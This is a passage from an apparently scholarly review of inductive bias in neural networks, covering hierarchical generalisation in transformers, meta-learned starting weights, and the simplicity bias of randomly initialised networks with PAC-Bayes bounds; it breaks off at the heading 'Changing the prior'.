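Wilson and Frank took their nine-letter strings, in which a network had to output the middle letter, from *What they do when in doubt* (Kharitonov and Chaabouni, 2020). That study compared a hierarchical rule, which treats the string as nested pairs around a central letter, with the linear rule "copy the fifth letter". It measured a network's preference by how compactly the network could encode data that followed each rule.

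Suppose Alice and Bob have identical copies of a network. Both have the inputs, but only Alice has the outputs, and she wants to send them to Bob. After they train their networks on the original four strings, Alice encodes the next outputs using the probabilities that her network gives them. An output with probability *p* takes −ln *p* nats to encode (a nat is about 1.44 bits), so an output with probability 99% takes 0.01 nats and one with probability 1% takes 4.6. Both then retrain their networks with the new examples included, and Alice sends more outputs. If the outputs follow a rule that the network already favours or can learn quickly, the whole message is short.

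These are the costs under the two rules, with the share of 100 random starts in which the network always gave the middle letter:

| Network | Cost of "middle letter" (nats) | Cost of "fifth letter" (nats) | Always gave the middle letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM without attention | 31.04 | 61.84 | 5% |
| LSTM with attention | 26.32 | 57.20 | 30% |
| Convolutional network | 202.64 | 0.00 | 0% |
| Transformer | 4.84 | 35.04 | 69% |

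The measure can detect a preference even when networks rarely follow a rule perfectly. Hardly any LSTMs without attention followed the middle-letter rule perfectly, but outputs that followed it still had much shorter encodings. Kharitonov and Chaabouni concluded that LSTMs and transformers prefer hierarchical rules, whereas McCoy and colleagues had found that LSTMs prefer linear ones. Kharitonov and Chaabouni attribute the disagreement to dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. They used a dropout rate of 50%, while McCoy and colleagues used 10%. When Kharitonov and Chaabouni lowered their rate, their networks shifted towards linear rules.

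Wilson and Frank's test refuted the conclusion about transformers by showing that most of them gave the rarest letter. Even a measure as sensitive as this one could not have detected this on the original test strings, because the rarest letter was always the middle one, so the messages to Bob would have been the same either way.

Wilson and Frank then tried to make the hierarchical rule easier to learn by adding brackets, so that *babab* became *[b[a[b]a]b]*. A network now only had to find the letter directly between an opening and a closing bracket. Most convolutional networks began to give the middle letter every time. Transformers still tended to give the rarest letter, though less consistently.

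The same problem arose in a task about combining meanings. Networks learned to translate 40 symbols and, for some of these, to triple the translation when the symbol appeared with a word meaning "thrice". Kharitonov and Chaabouni found that after 36 examples of tripling, 75% of their convolutional networks tripled all the remaining symbols correctly. But they tested only the four remaining symbols and considered only one alternative, in which the network ignores "thrice". Wilson and Frank tested about 50 new symbols and sorted the answers into 22 patterns. Almost no network followed one pattern throughout, and many answers had the right length but contained the wrong symbols.

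A test with two candidate rules can therefore show only which rule better fits a network's outputs. It is reasonable to say that transformers usually choose the rarest letter over the middle or the fifth after those four strings, but saying that they have a hierarchical or counting bias goes well beyond the evidence, because another rule might fit the same outputs. Researchers can't list every possible rule, but they can exclude likely ones. For example, McCoy and colleagues left out test questions in which one auxiliary was singular and the other plural, since a network could have chosen correctly by matching the auxiliary to the subject's number.

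### Longer training and a different objective

In 2021 and 2022, researchers reported that transformers also chose the linear rule for English questions. *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) found that those studies had stopped training too early. Researchers usually stop training once accuracy on ordinary held-out sentences stops improving. When Murty and colleagues trained far beyond that point, average accuracy on the disambiguating sentences rose to about 80%, compared with less than 20% in the earlier work, and several networks were nearly perfect.

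This resembles the delayed generalisation on modular addition, but there the network first memorises its training examples. Here the network already does well on new sentences of the familiar kind, and it later changes the rule it applies to unfamiliar kinds.

Murty and colleagues' study differed from the earlier ones in training objective as well as training length, as Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) noticed in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*. The networks in the earlier studies learned only to produce the output sentence, whereas Murty and colleagues used language modelling, in which the network learns to predict every word, including those of the input. For the statement "my walrus does move the dogs that do wait" and its question, a language model learns from all 21 words and symbols, while a network trained only to produce the output learns from the last 10.

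Ahuja and colleagues compared five training objectives, and only language modelling led to strong hierarchical generalisation on all five grammatical tasks. On English questions it averaged about 75%, with some random starts reaching 100%. They tried many network sizes with the other objectives, and the best average was 60%, from a transformer that read the input in the same way as the language model but did not have to predict it. A GRU also followed the hierarchical rule when trained as a language model but not when trained only on outputs, so the effect of the objective is not limited to transformers.

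A network can contain both the hierarchical and the linear rule at once. Ahuja and colleagues took a transformer partway through training, when it chose the main auxiliary 30% of the time, and switched off some of its attention heads. One resulting network chose the main auxiliary 100% of the time, and another always followed the linear rule while still doing perfectly on ordinary sentences. Both versions could still be found late in training. But when the training data included 10,000 questions that only the hierarchical rule fits, no linear version appeared.

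### Why predicting every word might favour hierarchy

Moving the first auxiliary seems simpler than working out the structure of a sentence. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that this is no longer true when a network must model whole sentences, because a grammar without phrases has to repeat the same information in many places. They tested the idea on sentences in which a verb must agree with its subject, using grammars written by hand. Each grammar's score was the logarithm of its prior probability, which is higher for grammars with fewer symbols and rules, plus the logarithm of the probability it gives the data. A score closer to zero is better:

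| Grammar | 120 sentence types | 12 sentence types |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | −1,006 | −203 |
| Linear | −1,235 | −220 |
| A list of the sentence types | −5,141 | −311 |
| Any kind of word can follow any other | −2,355 | −172 |

With 120 sentence types, the linear grammar fitted the data slightly better than the hierarchical one, but it needed 63 rules instead of 38. A transformer trained on these sentences chose the hierarchical verb form nearly every time. With only 12 types, the crude grammar in the last row scored best, and a transformer trained on as many sentences as before favoured neither the hierarchical rule nor the linear one.

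This account does well on the independent description test because researchers can score the grammars without training a network. It also gives a reason why a hierarchical rule should suit varied sentences. But it rests on two datasets, and in the smaller one the hierarchical grammar scored better than the linear grammar even though the transformer showed no preference between them. The calculation also doesn't refer to any feature of the transformer. If the account is right, the result comes mainly from the sentences and the objective, together with some general preference for short descriptions.

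### The sentences that were only there to be copied

Researchers designed the training questions to be neutral between the two rules, but the rest of the training data may favour one. McCoy and colleagues found a sign of this when they trained GRUs on questions and tense changes together. In one version, accuracy on the ambiguous tense task rose to 99%. They traced the improvement to sentences in the question data that happened to show a verb agreeing with a distant subject, not to anything the networks had learned about forming questions.

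Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, tested the influence of the copied statements by changing only those statements and keeping the transformer, the objective and the ambiguous questions the same. In some statements, a clause separated the subject from its verb (centre embedding), as in "the newts who don't fly do see my yak". In others, any extra clause came at the end, as in "the newts do see my yak who does fly".

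When the training data contained no centre-embedded statements, none of the networks from 50 random starts learned the hierarchical rule. When every copied statement was centre-embedded, the networks strongly favoured the hierarchical rule. All the networks had perfect accuracy on ordinary test sentences.

Centre embedding probably helps because it makes nearby words a poor guide to the verb. In "the newts do see", the subject comes just before the auxiliary, but in "the newts who don't fly do see", a network has to connect "do" with a noun several words back. A language model has to make this connection while predicting the input, which may be why language modelling and centre-embedded statements both favour the hierarchical rule.

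The variety of the statements also mattered. Qin and colleagues counted the different grammatical structures among the centre-embedded statements. With fewer than 5 structures, networks applied the hierarchical rule to the structures they had seen but not to new ones. With at least 50, they reliably learned it as a general rule. With between 5 and 20, accuracy on the disambiguating questions often swung up and down during training. Mixtures of the two kinds of statement could also make training unstable. The runs that settled ended at either 0% or 100% accuracy, so averaging over them can suggest a moderate preference that no single network has.

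These experiments show that training on questions that fit both rules doesn't isolate the architecture's bias if other sentences in the training set favour one of them. On the rival sources test, the architecture can't by itself explain why an ordinary transformer learns the hierarchical rule, because the same architecture learns the linear rule from slightly different data.

### Depth, stacks and ordinary text

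Architecture still affects how likely a network is to learn the hierarchical rule. Murty and colleagues trained transformers with 2 to 10 layers and found that those of intermediate depth learned it most often, while the shallowest and deepest rarely or never did. The researchers also measured how closely a tree-structured computation could approximate each network's own, and networks of the best depth scored highest. This measure describes what a network has learned but doesn't explain why intermediate depth would encourage it.

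DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, made a more targeted change by giving transformers a stack, a form of memory that returns the most recently stored item first. A stack suits nested clauses because a reader can set "the newts" aside, deal with "who don't fly", and then return to "the newts" to find the verb. The networks were given no syntax trees and had to learn how to use the stack from the sentences alone. The most successful version keeps track of many possible analyses of a sentence at once.

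A transformer with this stack in one of its five layers gave the complete, correct hierarchical question an average probability of 32%, where earlier networks without trees had typically given it about 0%. An ordinary transformer of the same size, trained on the same data with the same objective, usually began with the main auxiliary, but its complete sentences matched the linear rule more often. Scoring the first word instead of the whole sentence can therefore reverse the conclusion about a network.

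This is the best evidence that an architectural feature can favour hierarchical rules without ready-made trees. The feature has an independent description, and there is good reason to expect it to suit grammar. But its effect depends on the task. When the networks had to change "did" to "do" or "does", even those with stacks preferred agreement with the nearest noun. On German questions and English passives, ordinary transformers already preferred the hierarchical rule. DuSell and Cotterell say that stacks are no "silver bullet" and that the outcome probably depends on the data as well.

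All these experiments use artificial sentences with a vocabulary of fewer than 100 words. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, trained transformers on 10 million to 100 million words of the kind of language children hear and read, then tested whether they gave a correct question a higher probability than an incorrect one. Guessing would score 50%. The networks scored 56% after 10 million words and 52% after 100 million, although children usually master the rule by about age five, after hearing fewer than 100 million words. GPT-2, which has the same architecture as the larger of these networks but learned from far more text, scored 79%. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4 scored over 90% on every kind of sentence in the test, which also covered three other grammatical phenomena.

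Yang and colleagues also tried to make small transformers learn more from 10 million words. They guided attention with grammatical trees, weighted recent words more heavily early in training, or trained the networks on nested brackets first. The bracket training changes the starting weights, not the architecture. These methods improved the networks' grammar in general, but none consistently helped with the four phenomena that linguists use to argue for innate knowledge. Yang and colleagues did not try stacks, so it is unclear whether DuSell and Cotterell's improvement would carry over to ordinary text.

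## The same architecture with different starting weights

Training a transformer on nested brackets before English changes only the weights from which it starts learning English. A fully connected network can also be given starting weights with a convolutional pattern, and d'Ascoli and colleagues found that this improved its accuracy on photographs. If different starting weights can give one architecture opposite preferences, the architecture alone doesn't explain why a network generalises as it does. Researchers can test whether starting weights have this effect by keeping an architecture fixed and searching for weights that produce a chosen preference.

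### Searching for starting weights

They usually do the search by meta-learning, which means training on many tasks so that new ones become easier to learn. A common method from 2017, called MAML, repeats four steps:

1. Copy the current starting weights into a temporary network.
2. Train the copy briefly on a few examples of one task (the inner loop).
3. Measure the copy's errors on other examples of the same task.
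4. Adjust the original starting weights so that the same brief training would have led to smaller errors (the outer loop), then pick another task.

Starting weights can determine whether a network learns at all. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by a weight *u* and then by a weight *v*, and each task is to learn a slope *a* from one example, with input 1 and correct output *a*. If both weights start at 0, gradient descent never changes them, because changing either one alone leaves the output at 0. If *u* starts at 0 and *v* at 1, a single step with squared error and a learning rate of 0.5 makes *u* equal to *a* and leaves *v* at 1, so the network has the correct slope.

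Before training, both versions output 0 for every input. Ordinary training on slopes of 1 and −1 together would not favour either start, since 0 is the best compromise. The outer loop favours the second because it measures error after the inner step. Good starting weights can therefore help a network learn quickly without making its initial outputs more accurate.

Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, applied this method to a task that convolutional networks are bad at, judging whether two shapes are the same. Some researchers had concluded that these networks lack the necessary inductive bias. Gupta and colleagues trained networks with 2, 4 and 6 convolutional layers on ten versions of the task, each with a different kind of shape. After ordinary training, the networks scored close to 50% on most versions, the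 same as guessing. With meta-learning on the same images, the six-layer network was nearly perfect. It also scored about 95% on most kinds of shape when the outer loop had left that kind out.

The comparison somewhat favours meta-learning, because those networks could be trained on a few labelled examples before each test. Even so, the earlier failures didn't show that convolution was the obstacle. Depth did matter, since the two-layer network stayed at chance on most versions even after meta-learning.

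### Four architectures on the same tasks

Bencomo and colleagues asked whether meta-learning could give very different architectures the same bias. They meta-trained 430 networks of various sizes, including fully connected networks, convolutional networks, LSTMs and transformers, and compared them with the same designs trained from random starting weights. Their meta-learning method also learned how far and in which direction to move each weight in the inner loop, so the results are not due to the starting weights alone.

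The first task was to learn a concept such as "red and striped" from labelled objects. Four yes-or-no features, such as colour and size, give 16 possible objects, which the networks received either as pictures or as strings of four bits. With five labelled objects, accuracy ranged from 64% to 73% across architectures and formats when the starting weights were random, and from 82% to 86% after meta-learning. With ten labelled objects, meta-learning reduced the gap between the best and worst accuracy from about 8 percentage points to about 1.

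The second task was to predict the remainder when a number from 0 to 99 is divided by a hidden divisor, given noisy examples. When the outer loop used odd divisors and the test used even ones, meta-learning again improved every architecture and removed most of the differences between them. With 20 examples, the average squared error ranged from 5 to 35 for random starting weights after ten training steps, and from 0.9 to 2.5 after meta-learning.

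When the outer loop used divisors up to 20 but the test used 21 to 40, every meta-learned network had an error above 50. With 20 examples, each did worse than the same architecture after ten steps from random starting weights. LSTMs, which had been the best on familiar divisors, were now the worst. One LSTM, given 20 examples, kept predicting patterns like those for small divisors, although the examples clearly pointed to a different one. Meta-learning had given it a strong bias that was wrong for the new tasks.

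The third task was to recognise 20 unfamiliar handwritten characters from five examples of each, where guessing would score 5%. The test characters came from alphabets that the outer loop had not used:

| Network | Random start | Outer loop with 30 alphabets | Outer loop with 12 ancient alphabets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 28.5% | 75.3% | 60.1% |
| Convolutional | 73.6% | 94.9% | 89.8% |
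| LSTM | 8.3% | 26.0% | 10.7% |
| Transformer | 11.9% | 89.6% | 55.4% |

Meta-learning on all 30 alphabets cut the transformer's deficit against the convolutional network from 62 points to 5, but meta-learning on only ancient alphabets left it at 34. Five European alphabets worked as well for the transformer as all 30, so the larger deficit wasn't due to the number of alphabets. Bencomo and colleagues think the convolutional network did better with the ancient alphabets because of its equivariance, which doesn't depend on the alphabets used for meta-learning. The LSTM did badly throughout.

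They conclude that architecture is a weak constraint compared with the starting weights. That is fair for new tasks that resemble those in the outer loop. For less familiar tasks, the third experiment suggests that a suitable architecture can make up for gaps in the earlier training, although the networks failed on the large divisors with every architecture.

### Practice at combining words

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) used meta-learning to answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument that neural networks have no systematic way of combining known parts. They trained a standard transformer with about 1.4 million weights on 100,000 small tasks. Each task had its own invented language, a few translated examples and some new phrases to translate.

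Unlike MAML, their method has no inner loop that changes the weights. The transformer receives the examples and the new phrase together as one input, and its weights stay fixed during the test. What it learns about a new language exists only in its activations while it processes that input.

In the language used to compare the transformer with people, *dax* means a red circle, *wif* a green one and *lug* a blue one. Other words act on these colours. *Fep* repeats the previous colour three times, *wif blicket dax* gives green, red, green, and *kiki* swaps what comes before it with what comes after. Someone who has worked out these rules can translate *wif blicket dax kiki lug* as blue, green, red, green.

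After 14 examples, 25 people translated new phrases correctly 80.7% of the time. The transformer scored 82.4% when Lake and Baroni sampled its answers according to their probabilities, and 100% when they took its most probable answers. On outputs longer than any in the examples, people scored 72.5% and the transformer 77.8%. The transformer's scores come from the most systematic of ten training runs.

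The transformer also made some of the same kinds of mistakes as people, such as translating every word as a single circle, but Lake and Baroni had deliberately included such mistakes in the training answers, at about the rate people made them.

They also tested the method on SCAN, a standard benchmark in which a network translates commands into actions. In one test, the network is trained on *jump* only by itself and must then follow commands such as "jump around right twice". The basic transformer got 99.27% of these wrong, compared with 0.22% after meta-learning. However, the meta-learned transformer failed completely on SCAN's test of longer outputs, and on new sentence structures in another benchmark.

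A transformer can therefore be systematic or unsystematic depending on its earlier training. This answers the claim that neural networks can't be systematic, but it doesn't meet Aizawa's demand that systematicity follow from the architecture. Lake and Baroni themselves say that the transformer's ability came from data and isn't inherent in the design.

### A prior over languages

McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, tried to put a precisely stated preference into a network's starting weights. They began with a prior over formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow an exact rule, such as "one or more copies of *AB*" (*AB*, *ABAB*, *ABABAB* and so on). The prior gives higher probability to languages that can be defined with a few basic operations. The outer loop drew thousands of languages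 from this prior, and in each round a copy of an LSTM learned one of them.

They tested the LSTM on 56 other formal languages. It needed about ten times as many examples as a Bayesian program designed for this problem when it started from random weights, but nearly as few as the program when it started from the meta-learned weights. It also learned each language in at most two and a half minutes, while the program took up to seven days.

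The new starting weights helped less with English. After training on 8.5 million words of parents' speech to children, the LSTM's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, was 19.67 instead of 19.75. The benefit was larger for a small LSTM trained on a thirty-second of the text, whose perplexity was 51.2 instead of 57.4. The benefit was also clearer for sentences with repeated structures, such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen", whose repetition resembles that in the formal languages.

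*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) denies that the LSTM has acquired a prior. A Bayesian learner weighs its prior against the data throughout learning. Starting weights only determine where training begins, and nothing afterwards penalises a complicated solution. McCoy and Griffiths had trained the LSTM on small sets of examples for only 6 to 15 epochs. When Well and colleagues continued for about 55, it increasingly overfitted its examples.

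They also tested the language whose strings are some number of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s. After training on 1,000 strings with at most 16 *a*'s, the LSTM correctly predicted the end of the string only up to 38 *a*'s. Training on 100,000 strings raised the limit only to 45. The Bayesian program learned the exact rule, which works at any length. McCoy and Griffiths had missed this difference because their score covered only the 25 most frequent strings.

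Well and colleagues give convincing evidence that the LSTM doesn't behave like a Bayesian learner. The starting weights still contain an inductive bias, since they greatly changed what the LSTM learned from a few examples. This bias is weaker than a prior and depends on stopping training early.

### Inferring the bias of a pretrained network

Most pretrained models have an inductive bias that nobody chose in advance, so researchers have to infer it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) do this with a method they call an inductive bias probe. They train a model further on many small artificial datasets and examine how it extrapolates from each one.

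In their simplest example, a network first learns to predict sequences of moves along a line of five places. The researchers then assign 0 or 1 to each place at random and train the network on 100 sequences labelled according to where they end. If it has a bias towards thinking in terms of places, it should give the same label to any two new sequences that end in the same place. They repeat this with 100 random assignments. These are the resulting scores, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative:

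| Network | Random start | Pretrained on moves |
|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| LSTM | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Transformer | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Mamba | 0.26 | 0.57 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 | 0.62 |

Mamba and Mamba-2 are newer designs that, like LSTMs, carry a stored state from one step to the next. Pretraining improved the score of every architecture, but the transformer still ended up lowest, although all five architectures predicted legal moves perfectly. A network could score 1 on this measure by giving every sequence the same label, so a second score checks that sequences ending in different places tend to get different labels. The transformer got slightly worse on that second score with pretraining.

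In their best-known experiment, they trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict new orbits almost perfectly. Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The researchers trained the transformer further to predict this force, then used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions.

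The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were nonsense. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. With a simple method that had direct access to the true masses and positions, the program found Newton's law every time. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer predicts orbits with a collection of special-purpose rules and has no bias towards Newtonian mechanics.

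The comparison is somewhat unfair to the transformer because a small planet's mass hardly affects its orbit and so can't be inferred from positions alone. The researchers partly compensated by including two known forces from each test orbit in the training data. This should have been enough to work out how the force changes with distance.

Pretraining can be useful even when the network scores poorly on the probe. On the board game Othello, pretraining made the transformer worse at treating different boards differently, but raised its accuracy at judging which colour had more pieces from 75% to 96%. It did worse on the probe partly because the pretrained networks tended to treat boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. Predicting legal moves doesn't require telling those boards apart.

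### What the architecture still limits

Starting weights can't make a network do something that no setting of its weights can do. Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, give the best evidence that this limit matters in practice. They repeated McCoy and Griffiths's kind of training with 5,000 formal languages, favouring simple languages in some runs and complicated ones in others. If the LSTM were learning a preference for simplicity, the runs favouring simple languages should have worked better, but there was no real difference.

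A single language in the outer loop could help as much as 5,000 languages, provided it required something like counting, such as one whose strings have equal numbers of *a*'s, *b*'s and *c*'s in that order. Languages with simpler rules, such as any number of *a*'s, helped little. Goodale and colleagues infer that meta-learning gives the LSTM mechanisms, such as a counter, that it can reuse on later tasks.

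This account predicts that meta-learning on the same languages should not help GRUs, whose bounded stored state keeps them from counting the way LSTMs do, and it didn't. "Good starting weights" can be as empty an explanation of fast learning as "inductive bias", but an explanation based on a counter is specific enough to predict a failure. However, Goodale and colleagues did not look inside the networks for the counter. McCoy and Griffiths also found that their method worked less well for transformers than for LSTMs, and they suspect a similar reason.

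*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the planetary transformer failed because of how Vafa and colleagues designed it. It received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, with no indication that neighbouring symbols meant neighbouring positions. Even after training, its internal vectors for these symbols gave only a rough map of space. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead and added noise to the training inputs so that small errors would not build up. On simplified orbits, their transformer learned to predict by fitting an ellipse to the whole path, as Kepler did.

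The model learned to represent Newtonian forces only when its attention was limited to the most recent positions. This restriction suits the task because, over a short interval, a planet's next position depends only on its current and previous ones. The restriction is a kind of locality, in time instead of space, and an example of architecture changing which rule a network learns.

But the new number format and the added noise came before the restriction, and neither changes the attention mechanism. A transformer with a long attention window can also ignore distant positions, so it could in principle compute the same forces. The window therefore affects which solution training finds, and suitable starting weights might have the same effect. Changing the GRU's starting weights, however, would not give it the counter it lacks.

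## The preference of untrained networks for simple functions

Networks trained from random starting weights often generalise well, even though no earlier training has given them a useful bias. One proposal is that they have such a bias anyway, because most random settings of the weights produce simple functions. If so, the optimiser only has to find a function that fits the data, and doesn't itself need to favour functions that generalise.

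### Random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, gave every training image in CIFAR-10 a new label, chosen at random from the ten classes. A picture of a cat was then as likely to be labelled "lorry" as "cat", so a network could fit the labels only by memorising them. They trained the same networks on the true labels and on the random ones, without changing any training settings. All four networks fitted the true training labels perfectly. These are their other results:

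| Network | Weights | True labels, test accuracy | Random labels, training accuracy | Random labels, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1.6 million | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | 1.4 million | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1.7 million | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1.2 million | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

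Guessing would score 10%. Memorising random labels took only slightly longer than learning the true ones. A larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels on ImageNet, which has over a million training images.

These networks made almost no errors on randomly labelled training data. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that they would have made many if training could in practice reach only fairly simple functions, however many weights a network has. Such a restriction would have let classical learning theory explain a small gap between training and test error. A network's limits are also the same whether the labels are true or random, so they can't explain why it generalises from true labels but not from random ones.

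Techniques that discourage overfitting don't explain the difference either. The small Inception already reached 85.75% test accuracy without random cropping or weight decay, and using both raised it to 89.05%.

Both results are compatible with an equally strong preference for simple functions among those that fit the labels. If the labels are true, a fairly simple function may fit them, and training can end there. No simple function fits random labels, so training has to end at a complicated one.

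### Seven yes-or-no inputs

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, looked for this preference in a network small enough to study thoroughly. It takes seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns 0 or 1. The inputs have 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, about 3 × 10³⁸. The network has two hidden layers of 40 units and can compute almost all of these functions. Its activation function, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

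The researchers drew up to 10 billion random weight settings and counted how often each function appeared. These counts estimate the prior over functions, written P(*f*), which is the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes the function *f*. Some functions appeared many times, whereas if every function were equally likely, we would not expect to see any of them twice in 10 billion draws. The frequencies followed Zipf's law, under which the second most common function appears half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. With 2¹²⁸ functions, the law gives the most common one a probability of about 1 in 89.

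To measure a function's complexity, they listed the 128 inputs in order and wrote the outputs as a string of 128 digits. They then applied a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression, because no procedure can calculate the ideal measure, Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that prints the string), for every string. The Lempel-Ziv method reads the string from left to right and starts a new piece whenever it can no longer copy from what came before. An irregular string needs many pieces, while the function "return the last input" gives 010101… and needs only three: 0, then 1, then a copy of the pattern up to the end.

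All the functions that appeared often had low complexity. This agrees with a general result about maps from random inputs to outputs:

P(*f*) ≤ 2^(−*aK*(*f*) + *b*)

Here *K*(*f*) is the estimated complexity of *f*, and *a* and *b* are numbers that depend on the network but not on *f*. If *a* is 1, each extra unit of complexity halves the greatest probability a function can have. The evidence that networks favour simple functions comes from the counts. The formula alone doesn't establish this, because a prior that treats all functions equally also satisfies it, as Louis (2025) notes in *Inductive bias and feature-learning, two challenges understanding DNNs*.

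This proposal does well on the independent description test. Anyone can estimate the prior without training a network or choosing a task. Lempel-Ziv compression is a standard method not designed for neural networks, which answers Ebtekar and colleagues' worry about codes invented to suit the favoured functions. Valle Pérez and colleagues got similar results with other complexity measures, such as the length of the shortest logical formula for the function. Drawing the weights from different distributions made little difference.

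They found the same tendency in a four-layer convolutional network that sorted 1,000 CIFAR-10 images into two classes. They measured complexity by the share of images that lie very close to a point with a different label. The most probable labellings had the smallest share of such images.

### From the prior to a guarantee

Suppose we could train a network by drawing random weights until it fitted the training set *S* perfectly. Bayes' rule gives the probability of ending at a function *f* that fits:

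P(*f* | *S*) = P(*f*) / P(*S*)

Functions that don't fit the training data have probability zero. P(*S*) is the total prior probability of all the functions that do fit, which is also the chance that a network with randomly drawn weights gets every training label right. The data therefore eliminate functions without changing the odds among those that remain. If two functions both fit and one was 100,000 times as likely as the other before training, it still is afterwards.

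A PAC-Bayes bound turns P(*S*) into a guarantee about new inputs. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) For a learner that draws functions according to Bayes' rule, the version that Valle Pérez and colleagues used is

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/P(*S*)) + ln(2*m*/δ)) / (*m* − 1)

where *m* is the number of training examples, ε is the learner's expected error on new inputs, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set. It assumes that the training examples and the new inputs come independently from the same source.

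Suppose the training labels have a prior probability of e⁻⁵⁰⁰, there are 10,000 examples, and we want 99% confidence (δ = 0.01). Then ln(1/P(*S*)) is 500 and ln(2,000,000) is about 14.5. Dividing their sum by 9,999 gives 0.0515, and solving for ε gives an error of at most about 5%.

A guarantee is possible even though P(*S*) is only e⁻⁵⁰⁰, less than 1 in 10²¹⁷, because P(*S*) is the product of 10,000 probabilities, one for each label given the labels before it. The typical factor is e⁻⁰·⁰⁵, or about 95%, so if we revealed the labels one at a time, the prior would on average have given the right label about that probability before we saw it. A learner that does this well throughout the training set will probably do well on the next input too.

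If instead the prior gave every labelling of the examples the same probability, P(*S*) would be 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ and the same calculation would give a bound of about 50%, no better than tossing a coin. The no-free-lunch theorems describe this situation.

Valle Pérez and colleagues calculated the bound for networks trained on 10,000 images, with each dataset's ten classes merged into two:

| Images | Convolutional, error | Convolutional, bound | Fully connected, error | Fully connected, bound |
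|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 2.3% | 13.4% | 3.1% | 16.9% |
| Clothes (Fashion-MNIST) | 7.1% | 17.5% | 7.0% | 18.8% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 32.0% | 48.5% | 34.1% | 51.8% |

The bounds rank the datasets correctly, but they are 1.5 to 6 times the real error, and the one for the fully connected network on photographs is useless. More impressively, the bound rose with the error as the researchers randomised more of the labels, because randomised labels have a much lower prior probability. The same formula therefore covers both the real and the randomised labels in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

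P(*S*) depends only on the training labels and the untrained network. Some other measures of inductive bias depend more on the success they might be used to explain. *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias* (Boopathy et al., 2024) measures the inductive bias a task requires as the information, in bits, needed to pick out the models that generalise well from a wider set of candidates. If one candidate in 1,024 generalises well, picking it out takes 10 bits. This is a sensible way to compare how demanding tasks are, but we can't count the good candidates without knowing how they perform on new data. Saying that a network succeeded because its architecture supplied the 10 bits would therefore only repeat that it found one of the rare functions that generalise.

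The PAC-Bayes bound applies to a learner that draws weights at random until they fit the training data, but networks are not trained this way in practice. To apply the bound to networks trained with SGD, Valle Pérez and colleagues had to assume that SGD finds each fitting function about as often as random sampling does.

### Does SGD follow the prior?

*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* tested that assumption by training the same network up to a million times from different random weights. In the main experiment, a fully connected network learned to tell odd digits from even ones using 10,000 handwritten examples, and the researchers recorded its answers on 100 test images. Each of the 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible sets of answers counts as a different function.

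They couldn't find the Bayesian probabilities by drawing random weights, because practically no draw would fit 10,000 labels. Instead they used a Gaussian process, a mathematical model of a network with infinitely wide layers. In such a network, random weights give outputs that follow a joint normal distribution, so they could calculate how the training labels change the probabilities of the remaining outputs.

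SGD and the Gaussian process mostly found the same functions. The 913 functions that both found accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian process samples. A few dozen functions made up 90% of the probability under either method, and the two probabilities for each of these usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. The probabilities were also clearly correlated for other optimisers, for a convolutional network on images of clothes, and for an LSTM on film reviews.

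Changing the architecture changed a function's probability under the prior and its probability after training together. Adding pooling to the convolutional network raised both for the best function the network found.

The paper concludes that SGD is not the main source of the bias. Its results are good evidence for this, but the tasks were fairly easy and the test sets small. Both methods concentrate on functions with at most three errors, which is remarkable because these make up only about one in 10²⁵ of the possible sets of answers. But two methods that classify nearly every image correctly can differ only in which few images they get wrong. The researchers found that errors on different images were roughly independent, so much of the detailed agreement could come from SGD and the Gaussian process misclassifying the same few hard-to-read digits, as any two good methods might.

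They also couldn't compare SGD with the Gaussian process on improbable functions. The Gaussian process gives functions with many errors tiny probabilities, and SGD never found any of them in a million runs, so nobody knows whether SGD's probabilities for them are equally tiny.

### Changing the prior

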